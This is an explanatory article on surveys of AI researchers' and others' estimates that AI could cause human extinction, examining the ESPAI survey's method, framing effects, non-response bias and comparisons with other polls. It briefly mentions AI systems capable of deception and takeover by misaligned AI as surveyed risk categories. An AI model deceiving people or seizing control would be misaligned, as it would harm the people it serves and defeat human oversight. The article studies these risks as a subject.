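Half of the AI researchers who answered the latest Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, at 10% or more. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports this median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The research group AI Impacts has run the survey four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026, so the respondents did not know about the agent attack that prompted some of that month's warnings.

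Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond, and that the wording of the questions produced some of the worry. Respondents who entered a figure such as "5%" also may not have actually estimated the probability.

### How AI Impacts runs the survey

Most machine-learning research appears at conferences. For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. The 2016 and 2022 waves covered only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The respondents are therefore working researchers, and most of them don't specialise in AI risk. AI Impacts asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% called it a particular interest.

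Katja Grace has led all four waves of the survey. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) explains that the 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents, typically $50 each. It had also tested the questions by asking people to say aloud what they thought each one meant.

No respondent sees every question, because at each stage the survey software randomly chooses which question, or which version of a question, each person gets. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Random assignment keeps the survey short and exposes framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. If two randomly chosen groups see different wordings and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must have caused the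 difference.

Only about a quarter of respondents answered a particular extinction question because the other three quarters received a different version. This design has confused some readers, who assumed that the rest had skipped the question. On average, 96% of people shown an ordinary question in 2023 answered it.

### Four questions about extinction

Nearly every respondent to the 2023 survey answered two questions that mention extinction. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as unaided machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" (reproduced by the forecasting site Mantic, 2024).

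The other question asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has three versions. The general version asks how likely future AI advances are to cause this outcome, and another asks how likely they are to cause it within 100 years. The third asks how likely human inability to control future advanced AI systems is to cause it.

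| Question | Respondents who got it in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad" | Nearly all | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | About half | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | About a quarter | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because people can't control AI | About a quarter | 10% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The lowest figure came from the question with five outcomes. The figures for the other three questions were between 41.2% and 51.4%, according to a passage quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*.

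These answers are not quite consistent. Extinction from failing to control AI is also extinction caused by AI advances, so the control version describes only some of the disasters that the general version covers. It can't be more probable than the general version, yet the people who were asked it gave a higher median. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to picture, which is similar to the effect Yudkowsky warned that films have.

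### Results since 2016

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all its questions were identical to those in earlier waves, so readers can compare the answers over time. The last column gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Wave | Respondents | Median answers to the extinction questions | HLMI |
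|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 5% (one question) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 authors at two conferences | 5%, 5% and 10% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors at six venues | 5%, 5%, 5% and 10% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 authors at six venues | 10% on the general version | 2042 |

For the 2024 wave, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Portfolio combines 1,489 people's answers across the three versions of the direct question and finds a mean of 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

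The median for the general version doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 5% to 10%, but opinion moved much less, with the mean rising only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when very few of them change their minds. If 52 of 101 researchers say 5% and the other 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if two of the 52 switch to 10%. Some of the change may also come from different people answering, since about 10% of those invited took part in 2024, compared with 15% the year before.

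Many respondents were optimistic about AI and still gave disaster a substantial probability. In 2023, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. That is about a third of all respondents. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

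Respondents also disagree about how fast AI should develop. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 wave, 34% said a faster pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace and 29% chose the current one. They agreed more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that reused the question, reports that the general version in 2023 had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both figures summarise the same 1,321 answers. The median is the middle answer when they are ranked, and the mean is their sum divided by 1,321.

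If seven researchers answered 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 70%, the median would be 5%, with three answers below it and three above. The mean would be 113 divided by 7, or about 16%, and the 70% answer alone would contribute 10 points of that. Raising that answer to 100% would increase the mean to about 20% but leave the median at 5%. Answers can't go below zero, so no low answer can offset one of 70%.

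The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is more useful to someone who doesn't know which researcher is right and wants to give each opinion equal weight, because it still reflects a danger that a quarter of the field considers serious, even if the middle respondent considers it small. But the mean also gives a lot of influence to anyone who carelessly enters a high number. Journalists sometimes confuse the two. IFLScience, for example, calls the 5% median a mean.

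A single average also hides how far apart the answers are. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the political writer Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of the respondents in the 2024 wave gave 1% or less, while another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", so a non-expert has no consensus to follow. Respondents do disagree about the size of the risk, but the same quartiles imply that about three quarters of them gave at least 1%, which is an alarming probability for the end of humanity. A reader who replied to Hanania argued that extinction risks of 2% and 17% call for very similar policies.

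Low answers are also hard to interpret. Another reader noted that some forecasters may be counting on governments to restrict the technology. A forecaster who expects strict regulation might give a 2% chance of extinction and one who expects none might give 20%, even if they agree about how dangerous AI would be if everyone ignored the problem.

### Does the wording produce the worry?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined AI Impacts' invitation to take part in its survey because of the framing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes the same complaint, arguing that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens human existence. The article links them to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources and has become increasingly concerned about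 AI. Critics of the movement say this concern distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy.

Grace answers that AI Impacts tried four wordings and got medians of 5% or 10% from all of them. This is a good reply to the objection that one badly chosen phrase produced the result. It is a weaker reply to Dietterich, because all four wordings mention human extinction and three share the same long phrase about disempowerment. The answers therefore can't show what researchers would have said if nobody had raised the subject. An open question that lets people name their own worries could show that.

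The complaint is strongest against the question with five outcomes. That question is about the effects of HLMI, so respondents must suppose that someone will build it. It also asks for a number beside each outcome on a list that includes "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", which may tempt people to put down a few per cent just to fill in every line. Yet a smaller share of respondents gave 10% or more on this question than on the direct questions, which have no list and do not require respondents to assume that HLMI will arrive. So neither feature can explain most of the concern.

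ESPAI also covers risks other than extinction. In 2023, it asked half of the respondents to consider everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before it mentioned extinction. The 2024 wave asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and many of Scientific American's critics would welcome the answers. False information ranked first, with 83% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 77%. The figure was 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for AI causing a catastrophe.

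The scenario question helps to check the extinction numbers because it doesn't ask for a probability. A respondent who is bad with percentages can still say whether a scenario deserves substantial concern. Somewhat under half said the most dangerous scenarios did, and about half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment. The questions cover different outcomes and periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the worry isn't merely a product of asking for numbers.

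### Two dates for full automation

ESPAI's results give the best reason to take framing effects seriously. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,714 people when HLMI, meaning machines able to do every task, would be feasible. It asked another 774 when all occupations would be fully automatable, which it defined in nearly the same terms. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

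AI Impacts calculated both dates in the same way, so a difference in arithmetic can't explain the 69-year gap between them. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they gave the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they suggest several possibilities. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents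 may also have thought about physical work only when they considered occupations, or about when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be possible. If either of these last two explanations is right, the groups were partly forecasting different things. The gap remained in 2024, when the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

A smaller change in format also made a large difference. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would exist by a given year. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

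The median answers to the extinction questions differ by a factor of two at most, so they look steady compared with the forecast date, which moved by decades when the question asked about occupations instead of tasks. However, the extinction questions are also more alike than "tasks" and "occupations" are, so their agreement is a less demanding test of whether wording affects the answers. Nobody at AI Impacts foresaw the shift of decades, and some untried wording might change the probability of extinction just as much.

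The forecast dates can also change sharply from one survey to the next. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, so respondents had good reason to update. But if one year's news can move the date by thirteen years, the earlier forecast didn't rest on a reliable theory of how AI develops.

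### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Even a well-worded survey can mislead if the people who answer it differ in opinion from those who don't, a problem called non-response bias. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much results can depend on who answers. The study put a version of ESPAI's general question to people attending a public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The study used slightly different wording and took place more than two years later, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are likely to be more worried than most.

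Interview samples can also be unrepresentative. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high. Palisade Research acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

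AI Impacts doesn't select people by their opinions. It writes to everyone on a list, but only 15% of the people it contacted in 2023 took part. Grace replies that this is normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. That shows AI Impacts ran the survey competently, but we still don't know what the other 85% think.

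Most researchers did not answer, and their views could change the results substantially. Suppose that 40% of respondents are worried, and that worried researchers are three times as likely to answer as the rest. Then only about 18% of the whole field is worried.

To see why, imagine that AI Impacts writes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 182 are worried and 818 are not. A third of the worried ones answer, which makes 60 people. One in nine of the others answers, which makes about 90. The survey gets 150 responses, a rate of 15%, and 60 of them (40%) come from worried people. In general, if p is the worried share of respondents and worried people are k times as likely to answer, then

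worried share of the field = p / (p + k(1 − p))

With p at 40%, the result is 25% if worried researchers are twice as likely to answer, 18% if three times as likely and 12% if five times as likely.

Non-response bias could have exaggerated the level of worry only so much. Even if none of the 850 researchers who didn't reply is worried, the 60 who said they were make up 6% of the 1,000. Worry could therefore be a minority opinion rather than a widespread one, but it isn't confined to a handful of researchers. In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one participant thought the response rate did not undermine the main conclusions very seriously, while another doubted that such a broad group had relevant expertise at all.

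Worried researchers could have answered three times as often as others only if they had some idea of what the survey was about, and the invitation didn't tell them. It did link to earlier surveys, and some people may have recognised Grace's name or known of AI Impacts' links with the AI safety community. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* describes Grace as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In 2022 Grace sent the invitation with different logos, including the institute's, and all of them got response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace admits this was not a careful experiment, but a strong effect would probably have shown up.

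Some people may also have opened the survey, disliked what they saw and left. About 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none of them, but they saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the 5% who left partway through were the least worried of all and the 5% who then skipped the second extinction question were the least worried of the rest.

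The strongest evidence against a large bias comes from people who had hardly thought about the subject. ESPAI asks respondents how much they have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times), the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Worry about extinction can't have drawn these people to the survey, and many of them had probably never heard of its organisers.

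This result supports the median more strongly than the other figures. So many people choose 5% that two groups can have the same median even if far more people in one group answer 30% or 50%. Grace reports that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave "similar and somewhat higher numbers". If they were also more willing to take part, the mean and the share answering 10% or more would be somewhat too high, even if the median was accurate.

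The test also doesn't cover researchers who stay away because they object to the survey, as Dietterich did. An informal poll suggested that they could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though Grace thinks this unlikely. Suppose they do, that all of them would have answered 0%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. If 41% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, the share for the whole field would be about 38%, so a boycott on that scale would make little difference. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Only twelve used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

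Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise the risk figures slightly. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

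People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 wave think so because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws its names from. We can't tell which way this pushes the results. More than a thousand employees of such companies signed the July letter about slowing automated AI development, but they chose to sign, and many of their colleagues did not. The low response rate in 2024 also calls for caution, because most of Grace's checks use data from 2023, when about a third more people responded to roughly the same number of invitations.

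*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a different kind of selection effect, which reminders or payments could not remove. People who think AI will achieve great things are more likely to become AI researchers. This may lead the field to expect powerful machines too soon. The effect on the extinction figures is harder to guess, because someone who expects very capable AI could see more to hope for and more to fear.

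Together, these checks make it unlikely that activists produced the 5% median. They leave much more doubt about whether the share of researchers who see at least a 10% chance is closer to a half or a quarter.

### What does "5%" mean?

A researcher who has never considered the subject and answers "5%" within seconds has not worked through the argument about goals and control, and may only mean that extinction is unlikely but possible. Some people might choose 5% for anything they consider improbable, including events they would put at one in a million if they thought about it.

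Grace describes an earlier experiment, run by Ezra Karger and colleagues in 2023, that gives some support to this suspicion. Participants saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who were asked the usual question. ESPAI has never used this format. All four of its wordings ask for percentages, so their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of how the question is asked.

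Grace doubts that the problem is serious. Someone who means one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would choose 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 25% or 50%. If "5%" really meant a tiny number, we would also have to explain those answers, or else believe that the field contains many people with high estimates and hardly anyone in the middle. Respondents also don't seem to give much smaller numbers after more thought, since those who have thought about the question most give slightly higher ones. Grace adds that Karger's result is so far the only one of its kind, and that nobody knows whether prompting people with the example of lightning strikes makes their answers more accurate.

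These are good reasons to think that 5% doesn't stand for one in a million, but they don't show that a respondent who says 5% has any grounds for choosing it over 2% or 10%. Another part of the 2023 survey asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half the computing power or half the funding, and far more people than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%. Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question. People who answer the extinction question quickly may likewise choose a number based on their mood.

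Respondents may also be repeating a number they have heard. ESPAI's results have circulated widely since the first wave, and the invitation links to them, so some respondents probably knew that earlier colleagues had said 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 language models. It cautions that their answers are not independent judgements and likely echo training data, including published surveys of experts. A researcher with no view of their own might borrow a figure in much the same way. If many did so, the stability of the median from 2016 to 2023 would be weaker support for the figure than it seems.

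It is also unclear how much of the 5% or 10% refers to extinction. The direct question includes permanent and severe disempowerment because AI Impacts wanted to cover every outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. A respondent could give 10% to the combined outcome and only 1% to everyone dying. Grace sees some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low, because a number of respondents commented on other disasters and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. The Washington Examiner's headline of a "5% or greater risk of extinction" therefore overstates the survey's finding.

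The organisers themselves urge caution about the numbers. Grace and colleagues write that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", because the respondents know about AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting. Grace also points out that the answers differ so much that most respondents must be quite wrong. According to the Washington Examiner, Grace says the precise figure matters much less than the fact that so many researchers think the danger is more than tiny.

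Grace thinks the ESPAI survey is useful mainly because it shows that some people who work in AI are worried. People used to say that none were, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax if it had been true. Governments also have to make decisions about AI before anyone has a trustworthy model of the danger, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of the official in charge. Grace advises treating the figures as rough estimates and responding to them by studying the risk more thoroughly, instead of basing policy on the exact percentages.

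## Do other surveys of experts agree?

Other surveys put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster anywhere from 0.38% to 34%. Much of that range comes from differences in who was surveyed and which disasters they were asked about. When pollsters have asked AI specialists about outcomes like those in ESPAI, the typical answer has mostly been between 3% and 10%.

### An early poll of four groups

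In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts to find out how many shared a fear that others dismissed as science fiction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that they invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 responses. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than ESPAI's "every task". They then divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

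| Group | Responses | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 8% |

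The mean for all respondents was 18%, but two thirds of them came from the conferences. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors, who mostly did technical work, would have had a combined mean of about 7%. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so those participants knew who was asking, and they answered far more often than the other two groups. Enthusiasm for AGI can't fully explain the higher figures, because many of the philosophy conference's participants were sceptical that AI would progress easily.

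Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to answer. Only three did, too few to show what the other non-respondents thought.

In about 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Among those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. The worry therefore extended beyond a few prominent figures such as Wiener and Good.

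### What researchers name as their main worry

A University College London (UCL) survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Unlike ESPAI's extinction questions, this question let them name their own worries. The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, some of which appear below.

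| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as by criminals | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth among the researchers' concerns, below hype. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, makes the same case in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, but points out that more researchers worried about controlling advanced AI than about existential risk.

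That larger group matters because losing control of AI is how extinction is supposed to happen. Alignment and control, existential risk and a small category for human disempowerment (1.0%) together make up at most 8.4% of answers, about the same as misinformation. The total may be lower because the coders could put one answer in as many as three categories. Everyday harms were still mentioned far more often when their categories are also combined, with nearly a quarter of answers mentioning some kind of bad, excessive or uncritical use of AI.

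The result is compatible with ESPAI. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry most about misinformation, which is already doing damage. ESPAI's respondents also rated false information as the most deserving of concern among various scenarios. Researchers' priorities in the two surveys are much closer than the figures of 3% and 10% suggest.

Two of the published answers mention science fiction, and both reject it. One respondent feared what people would do with fairly stupid AI, not a rogue machine like HAL or Skynet, the computer network in *The Terminator*. Another complained that people treat AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". The team chose these answers as examples, so we can't tell how common such remarks were.

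O'Donovan's team invited 99,516 randomly selected authors of AI papers posted to a preprint site since 2020. The survey ran in English from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were not paid. The published response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The final analysis covers 4,260 people, only about 4% of those invited, which is a smaller share than in any recent wave of ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. The sample also includes social scientists who study AI and researchers from other fields who use it as a tool, so many respondents may know little about how the most advanced models behave.

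According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw a rough balance and 9% saw more risks. But people can approve of a technology and still consider it dangerous. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which the UCL team cites, 41% perceived both high risks and high benefits.

Worry about extinction also varies with whether people expect AGI. About half of the UCL respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. But those who agreed were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

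### AI experts against forecasters

AI researchers may know their field well and still be bad at estimating probabilities. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting short-term events. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 169 people took part between June and October and went through four stages of forecasting and discussion.

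The groups differed widely on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, a ratio of about eight. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a ratio of almost 40. For 2030, they were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. Both groups thought extinction within eight years extremely unlikely, so the ratio for 2030 is large even though the medians differ by only about 0.02 percentage points.

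Participants received background reading, wrote out their reasons and could earn money by persuading others, but very few changed their minds. The reading may have influenced the experts, because it listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. But the superforecasters received the same list and settled on a number more than ten times smaller.

Experts on other dangers also gave higher figures than the superforecasters. The median nuclear specialist put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 3%, some 40 times the superforecasters' median. Only 14 nuclear specialists answered, but the result suggests that people who study a danger tend to rate it higher than outsiders do. They may understand it better, or they may have chosen the field because it frightened them. Either way, science fiction isn't needed to explain why AI experts were more worried than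 superforecasters.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the domain experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. Their median estimates for a catastrophe, which the institute defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity, were 20% and 9%.

The superforecasters' records are a reason to take their lower figures seriously, but they earned those records on questions that were settled quickly and seldom involved very small probabilities. Checking the accuracy of a person's one-in-a-million forecasts would require a vast number of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared the two groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate. Among the experts, accuracy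 on these questions had no meaningful relationship with estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' reputation is therefore a weak reason to prefer their 0.38% to the experts' 3%. All of these forecasts were made just before ChatGPT was released.

### Disasters short of extinction

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes 277 expert respondents, including 63 computer scientists; the rest were economists, people in industry and staff at policy think tanks. LEAP is therefore less focused on AI researchers than ESPAI is.

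Its latest questions about risk, from May and June 2026, concern catastrophes rather than extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They gave separate estimates for a world of slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a world of rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

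| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These forecasts are conditional, so "10% by 2100" is not the experts' overall estimate. Someone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely could accept that figure and still consider the overall risk small. The two scenarios show that people disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

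In 2026, the same panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters therefore don't always give lower probabilities than experts, although in 2022 they thought extinction much less likely than AI experts did.

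Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, reported larger probabilities for a nearer date in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carried on as usual.

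"Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. The highest mean estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or skill at designing weapons. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%, and false information was at 12.8%. If governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the estimates fell to about 12% for dangerous capabilities and about 9% for AI misalignment.

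These figures are very weak evidence about extinction risk. A cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, and even a million deaths would be about one in eight thousand people alive today. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures are hard to compare with the 2022 tournament's, because its threshold for catastrophe was roughly 800 million deaths. Readers also can't add the 24 probabilities together, because one disaster could fall under several headings.

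The MIT figures still look high beside the forecasting panel's. The panel's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance that an event that might kill only 50 people would happen by 2031, while the MIT experts gave nearly as high a chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. Some of the difference may come from MIT's inclusion of intangible harms and its use of means instead of medians. The choice of experts probably matters too. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk and governance staff at large companies, members of government AI safety institutes, and academics. These experts rated only the risks they had expertise in, and the nuclear specialists' answers in the tournament suggest that this can raise estimates.

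National security professionals are worried as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the 111 people surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. The result can't be converted into a probability, because someone with a very low tolerance could give that answer while thinking the risk is small.

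### People who work on existential risk

The highest expert figures come from people whose job is to prevent such disasters. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%.

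The question doesn't mention AI, so someone worried about pandemics or nuclear war would have included those dangers, although most of the written comments were about AI. The respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought needn't make the future bad. Many were as worried about people misusing AI as about AI itself. When asked how the field should divide its effort, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, while the group leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI.

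Few people would devote a career to preventing extinction if they thought it had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, so high estimates from this group are unsurprising. A critic also complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas and had given them essays promoting those ideas. An organiser agreed that the event selects for people who are worried, but replied that many guests had formed their views long before it. These people have probably spent more time on the question than anyone else surveyed. Their answers are useful for understanding the most worried specialists, but not for estimating what AI researchers in general believe.

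### The public

Surveys differ on whether the public fears AI more than experts do. In the forecasting panel's 2026 survey, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance to the event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, little more than half the experts' figure. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and compared this with 28% of the public in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. The public seems to expect both less harm and less benefit from AI than experts do. In the British survey, more than a third of respondents didn't think AI could improve people's lives at all.

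Polls that use words instead of numbers can make the public sound much more alarmed. In a 2023 YouGov poll that set no time limit, 44% of respondents thought AI was somewhat or very likely to end the human race. However, 70% said the same about nuclear war, and AI ranked seventh out of nine threats. Another 2023 survey, by the research group Rethink Priorities, had people choose the most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. So many people may call AI a likely cause of extinction even though very few consider it the most likely one. Similarly, researchers can give extinction a 5% or 10% chance while only 3% name it as their main worry.

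### Why the figures can't be averaged

The table sets the main results side by side, with ESPAI for comparison.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 philosophers and AI researchers | Existential catastrophe, assuming highly capable machines | No date | Mean 18% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |
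| YouGov, 2023 | The public | AI ends the human race | No date | 44% call it likely |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3,718 authors of AI papers | Existential risk is the main worry | No date | 3.4% of answers |
| ESPAI, 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Specialists drawn from a panel of 272 | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
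| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 leaders in the field | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
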